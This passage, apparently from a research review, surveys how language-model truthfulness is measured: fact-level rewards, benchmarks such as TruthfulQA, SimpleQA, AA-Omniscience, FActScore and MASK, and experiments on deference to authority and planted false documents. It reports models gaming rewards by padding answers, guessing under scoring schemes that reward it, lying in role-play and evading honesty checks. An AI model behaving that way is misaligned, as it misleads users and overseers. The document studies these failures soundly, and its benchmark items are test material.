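| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
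| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The third row scores much better than the fourth on precision and number of correct claims. Only the last column shows that the third row's model padded its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Anyone choosing a model by factual precision alone would have picked one of the worst for users.

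The version with precision and relevance looks like a real improvement. It made 5.5 more supported claims per answer and 11.3 fewer unsupported ones, and the judge slightly preferred its answers. The model wrote its answers without a search engine, and a few thousand training questions could hardly have taught it facts about the subjects in all six test sets. More likely, it learned to write about the parts of a subject it already knew. For long answers this counts as being right more often, but it wouldn't help with a single hard question, where the model can't choose what to write about.

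Other groups disagree about how much a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared in advance, then adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* gives full marks to an answer that is sufficient and has no extra details, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding every additional fact. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes another safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how much a model can exploit a flawed reward but does not fix it.

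Nobody checked Chen and colleagues' results by hand, which would have cost about $4 per answer. They used models to check the answers instead, with different checkers for training and evaluation to reduce the risk that the trained model had merely learned to pass one checker's tests. Both checkers relied on web search and counted a claim as correct if the search results supported it. A true claim that appears only in an unpublished record would therefore count against the model, and a popular error could earn it a reward.

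## What do the standard truthfulness benchmarks measure?

Developers who say a model has become more truthful usually cite its score on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with fixed rules for marking the answers. The well-known benchmarks differ in their questions and in how they score a model for declining to answer, so the same training can raise a model's score on one and lower it on another. Most take their answer keys from sources that people already trust, which limits what they can show about hard-to-verify claims.

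### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans released *TruthfulQA* in 2021. It has 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and superstitions, and most of them invite a common misconception. One example is the question of what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Nothing much happens, but many people write that it causes arthritis, and a model that predicts what people write may repeat that claim.

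The three researchers wrote the questions themselves. They tested a first batch on the largest version of GPT-3, dropped most of the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on a model. Each question has several true and several false reference answers and a supporting source, usually a Wikipedia page.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would be 100% truthful. A second score, for whether the answers were informative, would reveal this problem, but only if the developer reports both scores.

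The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. GPT-J with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) was 17% less truthful than the version with 125 million. Lin and colleagues attributed this to the pretraining objective, which rewards imitating human writing, so models that do it better also reproduce more human mistakes. As a check, they changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on those questions.

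The pattern did not last. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that the pretrained model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and that it improved a lot after training on human feedback. That training probably taught the model few new facts. The pretraining data for a model of that size usually contains both the misconception and the correction, and human raters teach the model which one to give. TruthfulQA can therefore measure a real benefit of training for truthfulness, but only on subjects where the correction is already easy to find.

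Many published TruthfulQA scores come from its multiple-choice form and deserve little trust. In 2025 Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision tree, a short series of rules about the listed options, could score 79.6% with the question hidden. The TruthfulQA team responded with a new form that pairs one true answer with one false one. But because the questions invite misconceptions, the true answer is often a denial, so training that made a model more sceptical of everything could raise its score even on the new form. The questions have also been online for five years, so they are very probably in current models' training data.

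### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, instead tests whether a model remembers facts that few people ask about. It has 4,326 questions, each with one short answer that should not change over time. OpenAI paid people to write the questions from web pages. A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. Most questions also had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 got wrong. OpenAI estimated the finished answer key's error rate at about 3%.

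A language model does the marking. OpenAI's summary figure, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share right among attempted answers. This works out as

F = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

The F-score rewards caution, but only slightly. It rises from 51% to 57% for the imaginary model whose training cut its accuracy from 50% to 48% and its wrong answers from 450 to 200. Under its formula, an extra guess raises the score whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model at 57% therefore gains by guessing whenever that chance is above about 29%.

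Researchers at Google DeepMind later found wrong labels, near-duplicates and uneven topic coverage in SimpleQA. In 2025 they released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score at release, 55.6%, and by November Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Those scores are for models working from memory. A model with web search faces a much easier task, because each question is based on a web page that the model can find. In early 2025, the search company Perplexity reported that its Deep Research product scored 93.9% on the original SimpleQA. Anyone comparing two models on these questions has to know whether either could search.

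### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and their co-authors at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to cover knowledge that people use at work and to penalize wrong answers. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities.

Jackson and colleagues describe a program that wrote the test questions. It takes facts from official documentation and other well-recognised publications, turns them into questions with short, exact answers, and tries the questions on models from several developers to make sure they are hard enough. It also rewrites or drops unclear questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about how much copper a particular mine would produce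 at a given price. People only review the results, so the test is easy to extend, but its answer key is closely tied to what the chosen publications state.

The model gets no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if confident because declining is better than being wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, does the marking. It has a category for partly correct answers, such as "25" when the key has 24.8 and the question asked for one decimal place. The main score is

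Net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Declined and partly correct answers don't change the score. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in 2025, because only three models scored above zero. The best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 on October 27, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and revising those with errors or ambiguities. Models scored 2 points lower on average. The new version has a public set and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, 3,000 separate private questions. At launch, 86 models scored almost the same on both sets, with a correlation of 0.991. Artificial Analysis chose the public questions to produce this match, so the match is not evidence that developers avoid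 training on them. It does provide a baseline, because a model that later scores much higher on the public set than on the private one has probably been trained on the public questions.

Scores have risen a great deal in a year. The figures below come from two Artificial Analysis pages: the leaderboard on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for Claude Fable 5.2, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for the rest. Figures the company did not give are calculated from the formulas, to within a few points for Fable's hallucination rate and about one point for the others.

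| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4% | 38% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has both the highest net score in the table and the highest hallucination rate. In the net score, a wrong answer counts against a model as much as a right answer counts for it. If a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, Gemini 4 Carbon is the better model to ask, because it gives 21 fewer right answers per hundred but also about 8 fewer wrong ones.

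The hallucination rate is a poor guide to progress over time because it covers only the questions a model did not get right. As a model learns more, fewer of these remain, and they tend to be the hardest. Training that adds knowledge can therefore increase the hallucination rate even while it reduces errors. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the original questions right in 2025 and, by the net score formula, about 31% wrong. Its hallucination rate was about 49%, lower than Fable 5.2's 57%, although Fable gives far fewer wrong answers.

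A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, 8%. Its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. If so, it is tiny by current standards and can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must be declining most of them. The rate also changes with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% with high reasoning and 4% with medium.

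Artificial Analysis includes these results in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Unlike the net score, this combination can penalise a model for answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model with Fable 5.2's results learned to answer 1% of all the questions correctly, having previously declined them. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 60%, because the same wrong answers would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its overall score would fall by about 0.04 points.

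### Does the marking scheme make models guess?

Jackson and colleagues penalise wrong answers partly because of a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues. Most benchmarks score answers the same way as the plain right-or-wrong reward, so they too favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. Developers compete on these scores and choose training methods partly by them, so over time they select for models that guess.

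Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They concluded that new hallucination tests would do little good while the main leaderboards still rewarded guesses, and that the main benchmarks should change.

They propose writing the penalty into the question. The instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" gets 0. To test calibration without asking the model for a probability, a tester can repeat the question with thresholds of 50% and 90% and check whether the model declines more often as the penalty grows.

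AA-Omniscience adopts only half of this, because it penalizes wrong answers but doesn't state the size of the penalty in its instructions. As with TruthRL's reward, a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that responded to the warning about wrong answers by answering only when it was at least 90% sure would be following the instructions sensibly, but it would lose points. Gemini 4 Argon, which doesn't give a full answer to half the questions, may be doing this. The score therefore depends partly on how close a model's threshold for answering is to the unstated 50%.

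Other benchmarks have changed in a similar way. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, and Artificial Analysis now uses a multiple-choice version that lets models decline to answer. The original was one of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined.

Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that people would soon leave a chatbot that declined 30% of their questions, and that good estimates of confidence need extra computing power. Companies might therefore not want cautious chatbots, even if benchmarks rewarded them. But if the instructions state the penalty for wrong answers, a developer could use the same model with a low confidence threshold for casual questions and a high one for medical questions.

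Yona and colleagues' figures suggest that any such penalty would also eliminate many right answers, because current models are not very good at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones.

It is unclear how much benchmarks cause hallucinations in practice. The TruthRL training experiments support part of the argument, since a plain right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated declined answers. The claim that public leaderboards influence how developers train their models is more of an inference. Google's Gemini 4 models are evidence against a strong version of that claim, because they rarely guess even though most leaderboards still reward guessing. One of these models, Carbon, took first place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking when it appeared in October 2026. OpenAI, where Kalai works, has had mixed results. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% on the first version of AA-Omniscience.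 For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate could come from knowing more, since it is second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

### Marking long answers claim by claim

Benchmarks for long answers score each claim separately, as the VeriScore fact-checker does. Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced a widely used version in *FActScore* (2023), where models wrote short biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. "She was born in Leeds in 1950 and trained as a chemist" contains three claims, about her birthplace, birth year and training. A person or a language model compares each claim with Wikipedia, and the score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Models made more errors about obscure people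 than about famous ones.

FActScore leaves declined biographies out of the average, so a model can raise its score by writing only about people it can describe accurately. A model can also raise its score by making only claims that are likely to be true. FActScore counts true claims as unsupported if they are missing from Wikipedia.

Google DeepMind researchers replaced Wikipedia with search results in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their checker, SAFE, works in four steps:

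1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It sends several Google searches for each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it.

The researchers compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the annotators. These results show that SAFE was at least as good as paid annotators on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, where most of the truth is easy to look up. They are weak evidence of how well SAFE checks claims when a search finds little or finds a popular mistake.

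The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall, which keeps a model from scoring well with one safe sentence. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number a reader is assumed to want, up to a maximum of 1. With K = 64, an answer with 10 supported claims and no errors has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.16, so it scores 0.27. An answer with 50 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones scores 0.81. Declining to answer scores 0.

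A reader might well prefer the shorter answer, and no single K suits every question. Claim-by-claim scoring also weights every claim equally, so a biography with 49 correct details and one false claim that its subject went to prison has a precision of 98%.

*HalluHard* (2026) applies claim-by-claim checking to conversations. It starts from 950 questions in law, medicine, research and coding, and continues each over several turns, so an early mistake can affect later answers. The model must cite sources for its factual claims. The checker counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited reference does not exist or does not support the claim.

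Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. Even when search finds a real court judgment, the model can misread it. A lawyer who sees a genuine citation may also be less likely to check the rest. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so these percentages are probably out of date.

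HalluHard is closer than SimpleQA to the way professionals use language models, and checking the answers takes some expertise. But it tests whether a document supports what the model attributes to it, so a model that faithfully reports a mistaken medical guideline passes. A model that makes few claims also has few chances to fail, so a trial that used HalluHard would need to measure separately how useful the answers were.

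### Changing facts and repeated questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots on questions that matter to the public. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, it asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand against answers Full Fact had prepared. Some questions were simple, while others were about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

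The staff marked factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency from day to day, and balance on democratic questions. Admitting doubt can therefore earn a chatbot credit for transparency, but not for accuracy.

Chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. Common mistakes included presenting an old figure or policy as current and giving a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. A benchmark of unchanging facts can't detect these errors. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

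Full Fact relies on human judgement, so it can ask about subjects that most benchmarks avoid, but its sample is very small. If a model improved from 18 to 20 right answers out of 22, chance could easily explain the difference. The charity also publishes fact-checks that a chatbot with web access can find, so a chatbot could appear to have judged the evidence well when it had only found Full Fact's answer. In earlier work, Full Fact dealt with this by separately listing mistakes that it had identified before publishing an article on the claim. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full, which would let outsiders check the marking but would also give future models the answers.

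Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall score hardly changed, so they now run it once. A stable overall score is enough for ranking models, but a user could still get a different answer to the same question from one day to the next.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reliably answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It arranges 544 prompts into groups of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all four versions. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images, so the exam has little to do with disputed or obscure facts. The results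 are still a reason to repeat questions in any test of truthfulness, because a wrong answer may come from bad luck on one attempt rather than missing knowledge.

### Telling lies from mistakes

All the tests above score a false statement the same way whether or not the model "knows better". MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, makes that distinction. Suppose a model is told to act as a company's press officer, and a journalist asks whether the company has ever recalled a product. The company has, but the model says no. If the model says yes when asked neutrally, MASK counts the first answer as a lie. If it also says no when asked neutrally, MASK treats the model as honest but mistaken, and the error counts only against its accuracy.

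The main honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie. Dodging the journalist's question does not count as a lie, so a model can score well by being evasive. Training that penalises false answers could therefore raise this score without making any neutral answer more accurate.

### Which benchmarks could show a gain on hard-to-verify claims?

The benchmarks cover obscure facts and specialist knowledge fairly well, but none includes forecasts or untested scientific hypotheses. Only Full Fact deliberately includes contested subjects, and its standard for those is its own staff's reading of the evidence.

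A training objective could therefore make a model better at judging open scientific questions without changing any of these scores. The scores could even fall if the model disagreed more often with the publications on which the answer key is based.

| Benchmark | Where the right answer comes from | What declining earns | Hard-to-verify claims on which a gain could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The authors' reference answers, mostly with Wikipedia as support | Full marks for truthfulness, none for informativeness | None, since the corrections are well known |
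| SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified | Web pages, with two people agreeing on the answer | Nothing in accuracy, but a better F-score than a poor guess | Obscure facts |
| AA-Omniscience 1.1 | Official documentation and other authoritative publications | 0 points, against −1 for a wrong answer | Obscure and specialist facts with short answers |
| FActScore | Wikipedia | Exclusion from the average | Obscure facts about people, if Wikipedia has them |
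| SAFE | Google search results | A score of 0 | Obscure facts that a search can confirm |
| HalluHard | The cited documents and other online evidence | No claim, so no hallucination | Specialist claims that a document supports |
| Full Fact's benchmark | Answers prepared by fact-checkers | Possible credit for transparency | Recently changed facts and some contested civic questions, if the gain is large |
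| Humanity's First Exam | Plain observation and simple reasoning | Nothing | None |
| MASK (honesty score) | The model's own neutral answer | The same as an honest answer | None, since it measures lying |

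## How can a model's reliance on authoritative sources be measured?

Because most benchmarks take their answer keys from trusted publications, a model can score equally well by weighing evidence or by repeating claims from those publications. To measure how much a model relies on a source's authority, researchers have to change only the source.

### Changing who makes the claim

In the basic experiment, a researcher asks the model a question with a note endorsing one answer, and varies only the person or organisation behind the note. If the model's answer changes, the change of source must be the reason.

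Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models on trivia questions. They first asked each question on its own and kept those the model got right. They then added a sentence in which a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, this sentence turned between 45% and 88% of the right answers into that wrong answer. Most of the models followed the same wrong answer less often when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.

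Adding any sentence might change a model's answers, so the two researchers also varied the added sentence's wording for five open models. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" changed the most, which suggests that the source's apparent authority mattered. When they removed a pattern of internal activity associated with endorsements from sources in three of the models, agreement with wrong sources fell by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the pattern associated with users reduced it by at most 11 points. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore do little to stop it from agreeing with a misleading web page.

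Real sources and facts complicate these experiments because both may have appeared in a model's training data. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources and facts instead. They started with tables of facts about fictional people, organisations and places, and made a second version of each table with one detail changed, such as a date of birth. They then gave both versions to 13 open models and asked each model to choose between the two answers, first without sources and then with them.

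The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changes when sources are added. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 62% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because many models tend to pick whichever answer comes first or last.

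The models put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The experiment measures the models' preferences but not their accuracy, because the facts are fictional and equally plausible, so neither answer is correct.

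### When repetition outweighs standing

Repeating a claim could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues showed models one government table alongside two identical copies of a table from a single social media user. All 13 models then favoured the user's version, with an average shift of about 30 points. Listing two different users as sources of a single table produced an average shift of only 6 points. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, even though a second copy from the same person adds no evidence, as a second person might.

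This is a weakness for a model that searches the web, where many pages copy one another. An instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not fully restore the original ranking. Further training of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, worked better when combined with a prompt about credibility. In a comparison between government tables and tables with no source, it reduced the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government.

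### Measuring how far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, a model can compromise between sources instead of choosing one. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, adapted a measure from research on how people take advice. They call it the Source Preference Index:

Index = (model's estimate − mean of the other sources) / (focal source's estimate − mean of the other sources)

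The focal source is the one under study. If the other sources average 40, the focal source's figure is 60 and the model's answer is 52, the index is (52 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.6. The model's answer is therefore 60% of the way from the other sources' average to the focal source's figure. The index is 0 if the answer matches that average and 1 if it matches the focal source's figure.

The index is unreliable when the sources nearly agree. If the focal source gives 41 and the model gives 42, the index is 2, even though all the figures are within two units of each other. The index also doesn't show whether the model moved by the right amount. A model with an index of 0.6 relied too much on the focal source if the true figure is 45, which makes the best index 0.25, but too little if the true figure is 60.

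Pradhan and Goley gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They varied the support one source gave for its estimate: none, a sensible method with valid statistics, or the same method with impossible statistics. In one case, a sample of 2,400 supposedly gave a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, which is 0.06 percentage points wide. An interval for a sample of that size should be about 3.5 points wide.

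The table gives the index for cases where the focal source disagreed with all the others. The last two columns show the result after the researchers added a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
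| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. Yet all six models almost always identified the impossible interval when they reviewed that claim alone, though they rarely spotted a subtler error, a p-value lower than the test could produce. In one chat, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, but its final estimate was still 52% to 55%. The suspicious source gave 49% and the others averaged about 82%, so the index was between 0.8 and 0.9.

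Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism instead of discernment, though their figures are a little more encouraging. With the checklist, GPT-5.4 relied much less on the impossible statistics and hardly less on the valid ones, and Opus 4.5 cut its reliance on the impossible ones by about twice as much. But writing such a checklist requires knowing the error in advance. The study is also mainly about the appearance of expertise, which an unknown analyst can have as easily as a national institute.

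### Right and wrong endorsements

Following a source is useful when the source is right, so a fair test needs correct endorsements as well as incorrect ones. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they told the model in one line that a person thought the answer was, say, B. The person had one of four levels of expertise, which in medicine ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician.

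These are the changes in accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical questions, 54.3% of which it got right without help:

| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
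| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

Wrong endorsements lowered accuracy more when the endorser had more expertise. They also affected confidence, which the researchers measured by how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option. This model became less confident after a wrong answer from the first-year student and more confident after one from the physician. Even the student's right answers lowered accuracy in this model and several others, perhaps because the models treated a beginner's endorsement as a sign that the answer was wrong.

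The pattern has exceptions. In mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B became 11 points more accurate even when a professor endorsed a wrong answer. This odd result probably arose because Mammen and colleagues read answers directly from the models' probabilities instead of letting the models work through the problems. Without help, the 11 models got only 18% to 36% of the mathematics questions right, and deferring to a professor is reasonable for a model that is close to guessing. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

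Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 are called AuthorityBench. The one released in June, from *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), tests whether a citation changes a model's verdict on a claim. It pairs true and false claims with real and invented citations, which gives four combinations and more than 220,000 prompts. Seven models judged the claims, and another model graded their responses.

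Errors were most common when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The citation raised the share of wrong responses by between 3 points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22 points (Llama 3.1 8B). Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure under authority pressure, but the citation supported the true claim, so a model that deferred to it should have made fewer errors. A better explanation for at least some models is that a citation made them more likely to reject any claim, true or false. This would also explain why invented citations reduced errors on false claims by about 14 points for Llama and 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

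The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. An invented article in *Nature* had about the same effect as one in a low-ranked journal. Models may respond to a stated rank, such as "professor", more readily than to a journal's name, which they have to recognise first.

### Ignoring unreliable and fictional documents

In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) checked whether models ignore documents that deserve no weight as evidence. They had a model write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of particular websites, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan fiction site. In one pair, the encyclopedia article gives a fictional disability institute a budget of $11 billion, while a character in a short story remembers reading $9.5 billion.

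The test has three tasks, all with an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources:

1. The only document with an answer is unreliable, and the model should decline to answer.
2. A reliable and an unreliable document disagree, and the model should give the reliable one's answer.
3. The model writes a summary from both documents and should leave out anything that appears only in the unreliable one.

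The table shows error rates with fan fiction as the unreliable source and *Britannica* as the reliable one.

| Model | Only fan fiction available | Sources disagree | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

The o3 model nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the short story, and nearly always repeated the short story when that was its only source. It could evidently distinguish the two, so its main failure was answering when it should have declined. Newer models, which may have much lower error rates, have replaced all four.

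The second task's answer key is whatever the reputable document states. A model that accepted every claim in *Britannica* would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect when a model relies too much on a reputable source.

The problem is harder for research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, because a bad document can look respectable. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) created false documents with invented evidence and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low standing. Adding one such document to the search results raised the average share of reports that adopted its false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% across the systems tested. The rate varied with the institution's standing, but the document's position in the search results hardly mattered. Five models with web search had each identified every one of these documents as misleading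 when asked to check it. As with the impossible statistics, models didn't always use their ability to detect a fault.

### Recognising authority

The other *AuthorityBench*, from March 2026, tests whether models can recognise which sources have authority. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five models to rate web domains and compared the ratings with PageRank, a Google measure that scores a site by the links it receives from other important sites. The highest rank correlation was 0.75. A second part covers basketball players, films and songs, and its answer key is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page on each.

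Both answer keys measure prominence more than reliability. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a respected specialist blog can be a better authority on its subject than a general news site with a higher PageRank. Similarly, pages in 40 languages show that a song is famous, not that it is an authoritative source.

The third part tests whether recognising authority helps a model answer questions. It has 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine, each with ten web pages of varying authority. Qwen3-14B got 58% right when it saw all ten pages. It got 77% right when it saw only the page it had rated most authoritative from the web address alone, and 52% when it saw only the page it had rated most relevant. This is good evidence that a source's authority can be a useful guide, at least for questions on which obscure websites often spread errors. Questions chosen because official bodies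 had got them wrong might well give the opposite result.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested recognition by showing models screenshots of the same news article under the names of eight outlets and asking whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The main model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.88 with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, though it made some mistakes, such as placing the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*. A trusted name could also outweigh warning signs in the article itself, which the researchers consider a reliability failure. But the question was about the source, so a model could reasonably answer yes for a good newspaper with one bad article.

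A model's reliance on a source should be measured from its choices, because its answers about which source it trusts can contradict them. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, direct questions about credibility produced a significant preference opposite to the model's actual choices.

### Agreement with fact-checkers

An older approach treats agreement with trusted sources as the goal. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) define trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a question is uncertain or controversial. They collected 20,871 claims fact-checked by publishers certified by the International Fact-Checking Network. For the main test, they kept the 14,225 claims with a clear verdict, of which 88% were false. They gave the model each claim with the date and country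 of the fact-check and asked whether the claim was true.

Because so many claims were false, models are scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true claims a model accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. The smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 51%, and the largest scored 80%. The smallest rejected almost everything, including 95% of the true claims. It would have scored about 85% on simple agreement with the fact-checkers, ahead of the largest model at about 78%.

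The wording of the question also affects the score. A mid-sized PaLM 2 accepted 67% of true claims when asked neutrally, and 56% when the user mentioned having seen something "that claimed" them. When asked to explain why a false claim was true, it usually accepted the claim. A change in the score can therefore reflect a change in how sceptical the model is or in how readily it agrees with the user.

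There are good reasons to want a model to agree with such sources. Most people can't investigate a rumour about a vaccine or a banknote, while fact-checkers do this professionally, and certified ones must disclose their sources and methods. A model trained on the whole web has to give some pages more weight than others, and the repetition experiments suggest that if it doesn't favour authoritative sources, it may favour the most copied claim. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good.

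One argument against relying on trusted publishers is that they make mistakes, as Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that a consensus of publishers would be a better standard than certification by one organisation. Schuster and colleagues add that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people on the margins of society may know things that institutions overlook. Fact-checkers also sometimes disagree. Bashlovkina and colleagues give whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory as an example of a question that calls for trusted sources, but US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions about it.

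If fact-checkers are right about 95% of the claims they review, a model that always agrees with them is also right about 95% of the time. A model that sometimes disagrees will be more accurate only if more than half of its disagreements fall on the 5% of claims that the fact-checkers got wrong. This is hard to do, and for everyday rumours agreement is probably the best policy available. But the test counts every disagreement as an error, so it would penalise a model that was more accurate than the fact-checkers.

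### Three different quantities

Each test in this section measures one or more of three things: whether a model recognises authority, whether it follows authority, and whether it does so only when the authority is right.

| Study | Recognising authority | Following it | Following it only when it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Only through the choice of pages | No |
| Liao and Cao | Yes | No | No |
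| Schuster and colleagues | Yes, by direct questions | Yes | No, since neither answer is correct |
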